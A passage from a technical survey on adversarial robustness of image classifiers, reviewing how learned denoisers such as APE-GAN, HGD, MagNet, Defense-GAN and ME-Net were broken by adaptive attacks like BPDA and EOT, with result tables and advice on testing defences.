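| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. The comparison is slightly unfair to some of the inventors, because most had tested only fixed attacks, while Tramèr treats their results as claims about every attack within the limit. But readers tend to interpret such results the same way, and adaptive attacks later broke many of these detectors.

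Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. One detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, while the best classifier with a proven guarantee had 39% at 4/255. Tramèr cautions that this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because more computing time could plausibly improve proven guarantees. The theorem also requires a true distance measure, so it does not cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, which are usually measured by patch size.

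A defender can run the check before designing any attack, by looking up the best robust accuracy at half the claimed limit. The check can show that a claim is suspicious, but not that it is sound. The odds test was one of the two detectors that passed, but an adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

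## Testing learned denoisers and secret defences

A learned denoiser is a neural network that the defender trains to turn altered images back into ordinary ones, whereas a blur or a colour-depth filter follows a fixed rule. Training might let the denoiser remove an attacker's change while keeping detail that a blur would destroy. The defender can also keep the network's weights secret. Some of the best-known defences of 2017 and 2018 relied on that secrecy, or on attackers not knowing that a denoiser was present.

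### How a denoiser learns, and what it cannot learn

The usual learned denoiser is an auto-encoder. Its layers narrow to a bottleneck and then widen again, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average reconstruction error:

‖x − AE(x)‖²

The bottleneck cannot hold every pixel separately, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, such as the continuous pen strokes of digits. Adversarial perturbations lack these regularities, so the defender hopes that the network won't reproduce them. A defender can also train the network to turn corrupted images back into the clean originals. Gu and Rigazio trained one auto-encoder only on digits with random Gaussian noise, yet it repaired most adversarial digits, leaving errors on 5% to 12% of them, depending on the classifier.

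Training shapes an auto-encoder's output only for images like those in the training set. An attacker can search among other images, and need only replace Z(x′) with Z(AE(x′)) to include the auto-encoder in the CW attack.

Even a denoiser that removes small changes perfectly has adversarial examples. Suppose images are points on a line, with one class at 0 and the other at 1. The denoiser moves every input to the nearer class, so it returns an input of 0.4 to 0. But if an attacker moves an image from 0 to 0.55, the denoiser moves it to 1, which nearly doubles the change and produces a clean image of the wrong class. A smooth network does this less abruptly, but somewhere between the two classes its output still has to change faster than its input.

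### APE-GAN

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trained its denoiser as the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. A GAN's generator usually turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. APE-GAN's generator takes an adversarial image as input instead. Its loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the squared pixel difference from the clean original and 0.3 to a penalty for output that the discriminator classifies as a reconstruction. All the adversarial images used in training came from FGSM.

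APE-GAN reduced the error rate on CW examples from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier mislabelled 20.2% of clean images. Shen and colleagues present these as white-box results, but the attacks targeted only the bare classifier. The adversarial images were also so fragile that almost any denoiser would repair them. Shen and colleagues set κ to 0, and they kept the images as decimal numbers because rounding to 256 brightness levels seriously degraded them.

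Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, added APE-GAN's generator to the attack's loss and changed nothing else. The attack succeeded on every image. APE-GAN raised the attack's mean distortion from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. In the same study, a much simpler change, adding Gaussian noise to the classifier's training images and using no denoiser, gave more protection on MNIST, raising the mean distortion from 2.04 to 2.66.

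They also measured what the generator did to the adversarial images. Before cleaning, these images lay 4.3 from the originals on average, and after cleaning they lay 5.8 away. The generator had amplified the attack, and faint lines in the adversarial digits became more pronounced in the reconstructions. (Both figures are larger than the mean distortions for the finished attack, so they are probably on another scale, and only their ratio is informative.)

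### The high-level representation guided denoiser

A denoiser can also remove most of a perturbation without helping the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained an ImageNet denoiser only to minimise the pixel difference between its output and the original image. The denoiser was a U-net, an auto-encoder with extra connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. When attackers could change each value by up to 16 brightness levels, it cut the average pixel difference by more than 60%, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, which Liao and colleagues call error amplification, and by the top layer it was about as large as it would have been without denoising.

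*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from deleting parts of known perturbations, which no real defender could do. On ImageNet, with FGSM changes of up to 8 levels, deleting a random 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. This result applies to attacks that use their whole distortion limit and often end up well past the decision boundary. CW examples with κ = 0 stop at the boundary and are much easier to undo.

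To counter error amplification, Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser D to restore the classifier's logits instead of the pixels. For an adversarial image x′ made from x, the loss is

‖Z(D(x′)) − Z(x)‖₁

One version of the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) matches the classifier's logits, and another matches the values in a late hidden layer. With the logit version, accuracy was 75.2% against attacks that changed pixels by up to 4 levels and 69.2% against attacks of up to 16. Accuracy on clean images dropped only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. HGD works partly by adding a perturbation that pushes the logits back towards their original values.

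HGD came first among 107 teams in a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain, which ran each team's defence against the attacks from all teams. The result is good evidence of how HGD performs against attacks written without a particular defence in mind. Liao and colleagues' own "white-box" tests also used such attacks, and they concede in a footnote that these should be called oblivious. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) nevertheless credits HGD with improved robustness to white-box attacks.

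*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Athalye and Carlini, separately tested the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) and pixel deflection, a defence that randomly swaps nearby pixels. HGD has no random or non-differentiable steps, so they ran ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) through the denoiser and classifier together. Changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255 reduced accuracy to 0%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

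The CW attack has the same effect on a small scale. Li, Tian and colleagues attacked three complete systems on MNIST in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019). The table gives the accuracy of each.

| System | No attack | PGD | CW L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Auto-encoder trained against white-box attacks | 99.1% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
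| Classifier trained against white-box attacks | 99.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

The auto-encoder in the second row sits in front of a fixed classifier. At each training step, Li and colleagues attack the two together and adjust the auto-encoder to restore the right label, whereas HGD's training examples come from attacks on classifiers alone. On MNIST, nothing in the new loss requires the auto-encoder's output to look like the original image, so the auto-encoder in effect adds trainable layers to the front of the classifier. The two high CW figures, unlike HGD's 0%, are probably too high, because Li and colleagues mention no distortion limit, and a working CW attack without a limit should eventually fool all three systems.

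### MagNet

Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, accept that white-box attackers can defeat it. They claim only that it resists grey-box attackers, who may know its architecture and training data but not its weights.

MagNet's detectors reject suspect images, and its reformer cleans the rest. Both use auto-encoders trained without adversarial examples. The simpler kind of detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between an image and the auto-encoder's copy of it, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. An auto-encoder reproduces ordinary images well, so a large error suggests an unusual image.

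A second kind of detector compares the classifier's probabilities for an input before and after an auto-encoder cleans it, much as feature squeezing does with filters. It divides the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40 before the softmax, so it can pick up changes that feature squeezing misses when the network is very confident. If cleaning reduces a logit gap from 14 to 7, the leading class's probability at a temperature of 10 drops from 80% to 67%. The detector measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each set of probabilities lies from their mean.

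The detectors and the reformer stop different attacks. At low κ, adversarial images stay close to ordinary ones, and the reformer usually restores the right label. At high κ, the reformer fails more often, but the larger distortion triggers the detectors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dips at intermediate values of κ, where the reformer starts to fail but the distortion is still too small to trigger the detectors.

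Against oblivious CW L2 attacks, MagNet handled 99.5% of adversarial images correctly on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, counting rejections as correct. Its accuracy against these attacks on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80% for every κ from 0 to 100. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing an auto-encoder at random

To keep an attacker from aiming at one known reformer, Meng and Chen trained eight auto-encoders for CIFAR-10 and drew one at random. Their training loss rewards low reconstruction error and penalises auto-encoders for resembling one another:

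L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), A(x))

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, A(x) is the average of the eight outputs, and α, set to 0.2, controls how strongly training drives the outputs apart.

The CW attack hardly transferred from one auto-encoder to another. When it targeted any of the seven that were not in use, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. Accuracy under random choice was therefore about 80%, because the attacker picks the right auto-encoder one time in eight and then nearly always succeeds.

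Meng and Chen compare the random choice of auto-encoder to a secret key in cryptography. The comparison is imperfect because a nearly correct key reveals nothing about a message encrypted with a good cipher, whereas two auto-encoders trained on the same images for the same purpose behave similarly. Meng and Chen recognise that the defence depends on attacks transferring poorly between auto-encoders, but they made transfer unusually hard in their test by attacking a single auto-encoder and setting κ to 0. They also removed the detectors because, they said, the standard CW attack handles only one network.

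The two-feature classifier shows that the choice of κ can determine whether an attack on one auto-encoder also works against another. The classifier's score is 3x₁ + x₂, and the original input is (2/3, 0). Suppose one auto-encoder halves x₂ and another multiplies it by 0.1. An attack on the first with κ = 0 reaches the decision boundary at a distortion of 0.658. With the second auto-encoder, the attacked input scores 0.04, so the classifier gives the correct label and the defence appears to work. Enlarging the perturbation by about 2%, to a distortion of 0.672, brings the score to zero or below with either auto-encoder.

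### Attacking MagNet through local copies

Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet without its secret weights by training 32 auto-encoders of their own. The defender had a separate set of 16. They then looked for one small change that would get past all 32 local copies at once:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ₁(x′) + d · ℓ₂(x′)

ℓ₁(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ )

ℓ₂(x′) = Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

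Here Rⱼ is the j-th local auto-encoder used as a reformer, Dⱼ is its score as a detector, and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. The first loss falls as more of the reformed images get the target label t. The second is zero once the image passes every local detector. Binary search sets c and d together. The attack on dropout also added up the losses of many networks.

Two settings helped the examples transfer. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 so that the examples would cross the decision boundary by a small margin. They also set the local thresholds to reject 1% of ordinary images, whereas the defender's detectors reject only 0.1%. An image that passes the stricter local detectors is likely to pass the real ones. The attack then ran for 10,000 steps with a random target for each of 1,000 test images.

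| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Distortion without defence | Distortion with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The denoiser and the secrecy of its weights together raised the distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. A distortion of 0.45 on CIFAR-10, if spread evenly, changes each value by about two brightness levels. These increases are probably larger than necessary, because Carlini and Wagner didn't tune κ, the thresholds or the number of auto-encoders. The released code covered only MNIST, so they built the CIFAR-10 defence from its published description, and the original might differ slightly.

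Retraining MagNet's auto-encoders would not help in the way that replacing a leaked secret key does, because this attack never used the old weights. The attacker needed only the general design and suitable training images.

Anyone testing a defence with secret weights should therefore train several copies from different random starting weights, attack some of them jointly, and test the resulting adversarial examples on the others. Carlini and Wagner recommend generating the attack on a copy of the defence whenever the threat model hides the defence's parameters. Transferring examples from the bare classifier, as many defence papers do, leaves out most of what a grey-box attacker knows.

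### Attackers who do not know about the denoiser

Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defences against less informed attackers matter more. This argument is somewhat persuasive when a company puts a private denoiser in front of a public classifier, because an attacker can download the classifier but may know nothing about the rest of the system. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence and try to get around it.

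MagNet was vulnerable even to oblivious attackers. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked it with examples made for the undefended classifier. At its best κ, the ordinary CW attack got past MagNet on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images. EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the CW attack, succeeded on 90% and 80%.

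EAD adds β times the L1 distance to the CW loss. After each gradient step, it resets every pixel that has changed by less than β to its original value and shrinks the other changes by β. If β is 0.01, a change of 0.004 disappears and a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04. Lu and colleagues think dropping the changes to unimportant pixels makes the examples transfer better.

The most successful EAD examples also had more L2 distortion, 2.80 compared with 1.48 on MNIST and 0.81 compared with 0.13 on CIFAR-10. Extra distortion alone can't explain the gap on MNIST, because Lu and colleagues also ran the CW attack there at higher values of κ, which produce larger changes, and its success rate never exceeded 10%. Those larger changes set off the detectors.

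Their MagNet may have been weaker than the original, because they trained it themselves and could not reproduce Meng and Chen's results. After advice from Meng, they therefore tried stronger versions. On MNIST, they widened the auto-encoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 and added two detectors that compare probabilities. EAD still succeeded on 66% of images. On CIFAR-10, wider auto-encoders improved the defence against the CW attack, but EAD's best success rate rose to 94%.

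### Attackers who guess the wrong denoiser

A defender can also switch between different kinds of denoiser, or sometimes use none. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) compared five systems. One was the classifier alone, and the other four used a denoising auto-encoder, an auto-encoder that compresses the image for a classifier with a smaller input, both auto-encoders in sequence, or the compressed output from the middle of the denoising auto-encoder. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the CW attack was 6% to 10% when the attacker correctly guessed which system was in use and 80% to 90% when the guess was wrong.

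The natural response is to attack all five systems together. Mahfuz and colleagues did this by averaging the five systems' gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The table gives each system's accuracy under this joint attack.

| System in use | No attack | CW on all five | DeepFool on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier | 91% | 83% | 31% |
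| Denoising auto-encoder | 84% | 77% | 17% |
| Compressing auto-encoder | 88% | 81% | 41% |
| Both in sequence | 86% | 79% | 36% |
| Middle of the denoising auto-encoder | 87% | 80% | 16% |

The DeepFool column shows that many images have changes that defeat several of the systems. The CW attack didn't find them, so in the CW column uncertainty about the denoiser appears to protect the classifier almost completely. Mahfuz and colleagues ran the CW attack for at most 400 steps at each of five values of c, far fewer than the 10,000 steps Carlini and Wagner used against MagNet.

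The weak attack also affects their advice to defenders. They favour starting with the bare classifier and the compressing auto-encoder, a pair that takes about two minutes to train. The pair averaged 81% accuracy when the CW attack targeted both, and 52% when DeepFool did.

Random choice is weaker still if the attacker can try again. Suppose a system picks one of eight auto-encoders at random each time an image is submitted, and an adversarial image fools only one of them. Each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, so submitting the image ten times gives a 74% chance of at least one success. Meng and Chen also suggest picking the auto-encoder once per session. Resubmitting within a session then gains the attacker nothing, but the system picks again in each new session.

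## Testing denoisers that block or randomise gradients

APE-GAN and HGD failed because an attacker could compute gradients through them. Other denoisers round pixel values, draw random numbers or run an optimisation on every image. The plain CW attack can stall against these denoisers even when adversarial examples exist close to the image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this problem obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They describe three forms and a way round each.

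### How a denoiser hides its gradient

A defence shatters gradients when part of it has no derivative, or has one that is wrong or useless. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to one of eight levels. A small change to a pixel nearly always leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient of the attack's penalty is zero. Only the distance term still affects the search, and it keeps the attack at the original image. Increasing c doesn't help, because it multiplies a gradient of zero. But a change that pushes a pixel past a rounding threshold alters the classifier's input, so adversarial examples still exist.

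Gradients are stochastic when the defence makes random choices. A gradient computed for one draw of the random numbers can be wrong for the next, so the attack's steps don't move consistently towards an adversarial example.

Gradients vanish or explode when a denoiser feeds its output back into itself many times, as an internal optimisation does, because the attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it becomes nearly 14,000 times as large.

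### Backward pass differentiable approximation

BPDA deals with shattered gradients. It runs the real denoiser D forwards and uses a smooth stand-in S backwards. One update of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real denoiser on the current image x′ to get D(x′).
2. Run the classifier on D(x′), and compute the gradient of the attack's penalty with respect to D(x′).
3. Carry that gradient back to x′ using the derivative of S instead of the derivative of D.
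4. Add the gradient of the distance term and change x′ accordingly.
5. Run the real denoiser and classifier on the new x′ to check whether the attack has succeeded.

Most denoisers return an image close to the one they received, so the usual stand-in is the identity, S(x) = x. Its derivative is 1, so step 3 passes the gradient back unchanged.

For example, the two-feature classifier scores an input as 3x₁ + x₂. The eight-level filter, Q(x) = round(7x)/7, turns the input (2/3, 0) into (5/7, 0), which scores 2.14. The gradient of the filtered score is (0, 0), so BPDA instead uses the classifier's gradient at (5/7, 0), which is (3, 1). With a step size of 0.005 and no distance term, the update subtracts (0.015, 0.005) from the original input. Clipping returns x₂ to 0, so the new input is (0.652, 0).

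The filter still rounds 0.652 to 5/7, so the score hasn't changed. The next update takes x₁ from 0.652 to 0.637, which rounds to 4/7 and lowers the score to 1.71. After 40 updates x₁ is 0.067. The filter rounds that to 0, the score reaches 0 and the attack succeeds at a distortion of 0.6. Without the filter, an attack within the pixel limits would have needed a distortion of 0.667. The filter therefore makes this input slightly easier to attack, even though the filter's gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

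BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is inexact. It also depends on keeping the real denoiser in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

### Expectation over transformation

EOT deals with randomness. It first appeared in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), as a way to make images and textured 3D models that stay adversarial under random transformations such as a change of pose. If t is a random transformation and f is the attack's loss, the attacker follows the average gradient:

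∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)), for j = 1, …, n

Each tⱼ is a separate random draw, and the attacker makes n new draws at every step. If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to compute each of the n gradients.

Suppose a defence sets each feature of the two-feature classifier to zero with probability ½. The gradient of the score is then (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), all equally likely. One draw in four gives the attacker no direction, and another points only along x₂. The average of the four gradients, (1.5, 0.5), points in the same direction as the undefended gradient, (3, 1).

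An attack on a randomised defence may need to draw new random transformations at each step. Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resizes an image and pads its edges. They tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and said that attacking a wider set was computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the fixed-pattern attack had overfitted to its patterns. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which makes new draws at each step, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

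### How many samples an attacker needs

Averaging more draws reduces the error in the gradient, but halving the error takes four times as many draws. In the masking example, the first entry of a single gradient is either 0 or 3, with a mean and standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.47, and averaging forty reduces it to 0.24.

An attacker can also average over time, by taking many small steps with one draw each. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a result for smooth, convex problems. After T steps, the error is at most of the order of

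1/T + σ/√T

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Averaging n draws divides σ by √n, which turns the second term into σ/√(nT). That term depends only on the total number of gradients computed, however the attacker divides them between draws and steps.

Many attacks on neural networks behave roughly as if the networks were convex, although they are not. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran attacks on five random defences with one random draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients per image were enough, whereas the EOT attack had used up to 30,000.

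More draws per step do help when the defence is very random. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps of one draw each.

The recommended number of draws varies accordingly. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as typical. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond ten for the defences it tested. For the random defence in *DRIFT* (2025), however, increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at an L∞ limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits between 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws and was still dropping when the test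 stopped, so the figure for 20 draws is probably too high. A tester should keep doubling the number of draws, and separately the number of steps, until accuracy stops falling.

Even a large number of draws can't make up for a poorly chosen loss. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a defence made of random image transformations to be as robust as possible. Standard EOT left its accuracy at 70.8%. Their new attack averaged the logits over the draws and used the gap between these averages as the loss. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, and added a form of momentum. With the same perturbation limit of 16/255, it reduced accuracy to 6.3%, but took more than 1,000 steps to level off.

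A random defence also makes successes harder to count, because an image may fool it once by luck. *Stochastic Security* recommends judging an attack against the average prediction over many runs. Requiring the wrong label in at least nine runs out of ten is stricter, since an image that fools the defence in only seven will usually fool the average prediction too.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the methods broke six of these completely and one partly.

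| Defence | Dataset | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
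| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradients | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradients | 15% |

Most of these figures are for an L∞ limit of 0.031. Input transformations and Defense-GAN had L2 limits, and cascade adversarial training had an L∞ limit of 0.015. The last two defences train the classifier on adversarial examples and don't hide its gradients. The attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what their inventors had claimed.

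Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations for cleaning images. JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction both round numbers, so the attackers used BPDA with the identity function. They needed only EOT against random cropping and rescaling. Total-variation minimisation drops random pixels and rebuilds the image so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. Image quilting replaces small patches with similar patches from a store of clean images. These last two methods are random and non-differentiable, so the attackers combined BPDA with EOT. Guo and colleagues had reported accuracies above 60% for their best defences. At the smallest distortion limit they had considered, the new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest defence and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

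PixelDefend uses a generative model that estimates an image's probability one pixel at a time. It changes the pixels, within a set limit, to make the image more probable, then classifies the result. Yang Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier. They had ruled out an attack on the complete system because of vanishing gradients and the computation needed to calculate them. BPDA avoids both problems because it never differentiates the generative model, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

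### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN failed only partially. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image of a digit. For each input x, the defence searches by gradient descent for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Its inventors tested it with a CW attack that backpropagated through every step of that search. Although the attack had no distortion limit, it fooled the weakest version on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%.

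Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided the internal search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own images:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is the attack's usual penalty for a label that isn't adversarial. The gradient passes through G only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. This method, called reparameterisation, succeeded on every image and raised the mean distortion by a factor of only 1.46, from 1.45 to about 2.1. The generator can already produce these images, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave them unchanged and misclassify them.

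The real defence searches imperfectly, so it often settles on a different z and moves the adversarial image back to the right class. Against it, the attackers returned to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images at distortions of up to about 4.0, a large change for an MNIST digit. The remaining 55% is weak evidence of robustness because it depends on the search being imperfect, and improving the search would make the first attack more effective.

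### When the identity is a good stand-in

BPDA with the identity also defeated pixel deflection, which swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones and then applies wavelet denoising, a filter that removes weak fine detail. Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0% by changing pixel values by at most 4 levels out of 255. They also made the classifier output their chosen label on 97% of images, counting an attack as successful only if it produced that label in nine runs out of ten.

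The identity function approximates rounding, mild compression and swapping a few pixels well, because a change to the input mostly appears in the same place in the output, at about the same size. It is a less suitable approximation for a filter that suppresses much of the attacker's change, even if the filter leaves ordinary images untouched.

The earlier filter that multiplies x₂ by 0.1 illustrates this. With the identity as stand-in, the CW attack moves in the same direction as an attack that ignores the filter. With classifier weights of (1, 3), most of that change is in x₂, which the filter shrinks, so the attack needs a distortion of 3.33 when 1.92 would be enough. A tester who relied on this attack would overstate the defence's robustness by 73%.

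If a defence moves pixels, for example by cropping and enlarging the image, an attacker who substitutes the identity function for the transformation when computing gradients will assign the gradient to the wrong pixels. The attacker can instead train a small network to imitate the transformation and use that network's derivative, but this may work worse than using the identity.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared the options on BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defence that applies many image transformations in random order. The table gives BaRT's accuracy on Imagenette after 40 attack steps, so lower figures mean a better attack. Accuracy without an attack was about 88%.

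| Derivative used by the attacker | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-in for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, learned elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

The networks trained to imitate BaRT's transformations, which BaRT's inventors had also used, made the defence look about twice as robust as it was. Each output pixel of such a network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, too short a range to imitate cropping on an image 224 pixels wide. The networks had also been trained on untransformed images, but in the defence they received images already altered by other transformations. A bad derivative for one transformation could spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

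A tester should use exact derivatives wherever they exist and BPDA only for steps that lack them. If several differentiable approximations are plausible for a step, the tester can try them all and report the lowest accuracy.

### ME-Net

By 2020 most defence papers included adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often incomplete. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the inventors had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques, though no single attack worked against all thirteen.

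*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), one of the thirteen, deletes random pixels and then rebuilds the image by matrix estimation. Matrix estimation treats the image as a table of numbers and assumes that a few simple patterns, added together, account for nearly all of it. For most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns account for 90% of the content. The deletion is meant to break up the fine structure the attacker added while leaving the broad patterns intact. The classifier also trains on rebuilt images.

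Yang and colleagues tested ME-Net with 1,000 steps of BPDA, far more than most earlier tests used, and reported 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised this to 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for the same kind of network with adversarial training alone. They restarted the attack from different points but did not average its gradients over the random masks. They also devised two attacks for ME-Net, which left accuracies of 41.5% and 64.9%. Both were weaker than plain BPDA, so they do not strengthen the case for the defence.

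Tramèr and colleagues took the missing average, using 40 random masks per step.

| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA and EOT | 15% | 32% |

These results are for a fast version of the matrix estimation. A slower version, which takes about a second per image, retained 13%. The 32% is below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training and no denoiser, probably because the training used BPDA without EOT, which produced weak adversarial examples. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had the same effect in 2018, lowering accuracy to 30%.

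They also checked whether the identity was a fair stand-in. The fast version hardly rebuilt the image, so its output looked much like the masked input. Deleting pixels has an exact derivative, so they tried using it and applying BPDA only to the rebuilding step, but this attack was slightly worse. When they removed the denoiser and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, which better explained the remaining 15%. Training on masked images had apparently made the classifier a little more robust, and the denoiser contributed little.

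Another of the thirteen defences, mixup inference, blends an image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Its inventors tested it by averaging several finished adversarial images, each from an attack that worked poorly, and reported an accuracy of about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the undefended classifier's 42.5%.

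### A denoiser that reports high accuracy under BPDA

*Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) reports much better results for a denoiser that operates only on suspicious images. A detector computes 18 numbers that summarise the image's natural scene statistics, which are regularities in how a pixel's brightness relates to its surroundings. A simple classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. If it flags the image, the system applies BM3D, a filter that stacks similar patches of the image and removes weak detail from the stack. A small network chooses the filter's strength. Images that are not flagged go to the main classifier unfiltered.

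The system kept an accuracy of 69.6% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps of BPDA, which treated the denoiser as the identity when computing gradients. Kherchouche and colleagues compare this with 46.8% for adversarial training and 55.1% for ME-Net. The test deserves some credit because it was long and the system makes no random choices that would require EOT. However, the ME-Net figure comes from its inventors and predates the attack that averaged over masks.

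The main gap in the test is that Kherchouche and colleagues describe no attempt to evade the detector, although an image that gets past it reaches an undefended classifier. The detector caught every CW example on CIFAR-10, but those examples targeted only the classifier. An attacker could add the detector's score to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier detectors. The identity function is also a doubtful approximation of BM3D when the filter is strong, because BM3D is designed to remove fine detail.

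The MNIST results suggest that the attack itself failed. Accuracy stayed above 86% at an L∞ limit of 0.5, which allows an attacker to set every pixel of every digit to 0.5, producing identical grey squares. The system must give all of these squares the same label, which is right for only about one digit in ten. Adversarial examples therefore exist for nearly all the images, and BPDA missed most of them.

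Kherchouche and colleagues give no CW results against the complete system. In their grey-box test, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 83.7% at κ = 20 to 75.8% at κ = 50, the highest value they tried. The 69.6% comes from an attack that ignored the detector, so it is an upper bound, and an attack on both parts could bring it much lower.

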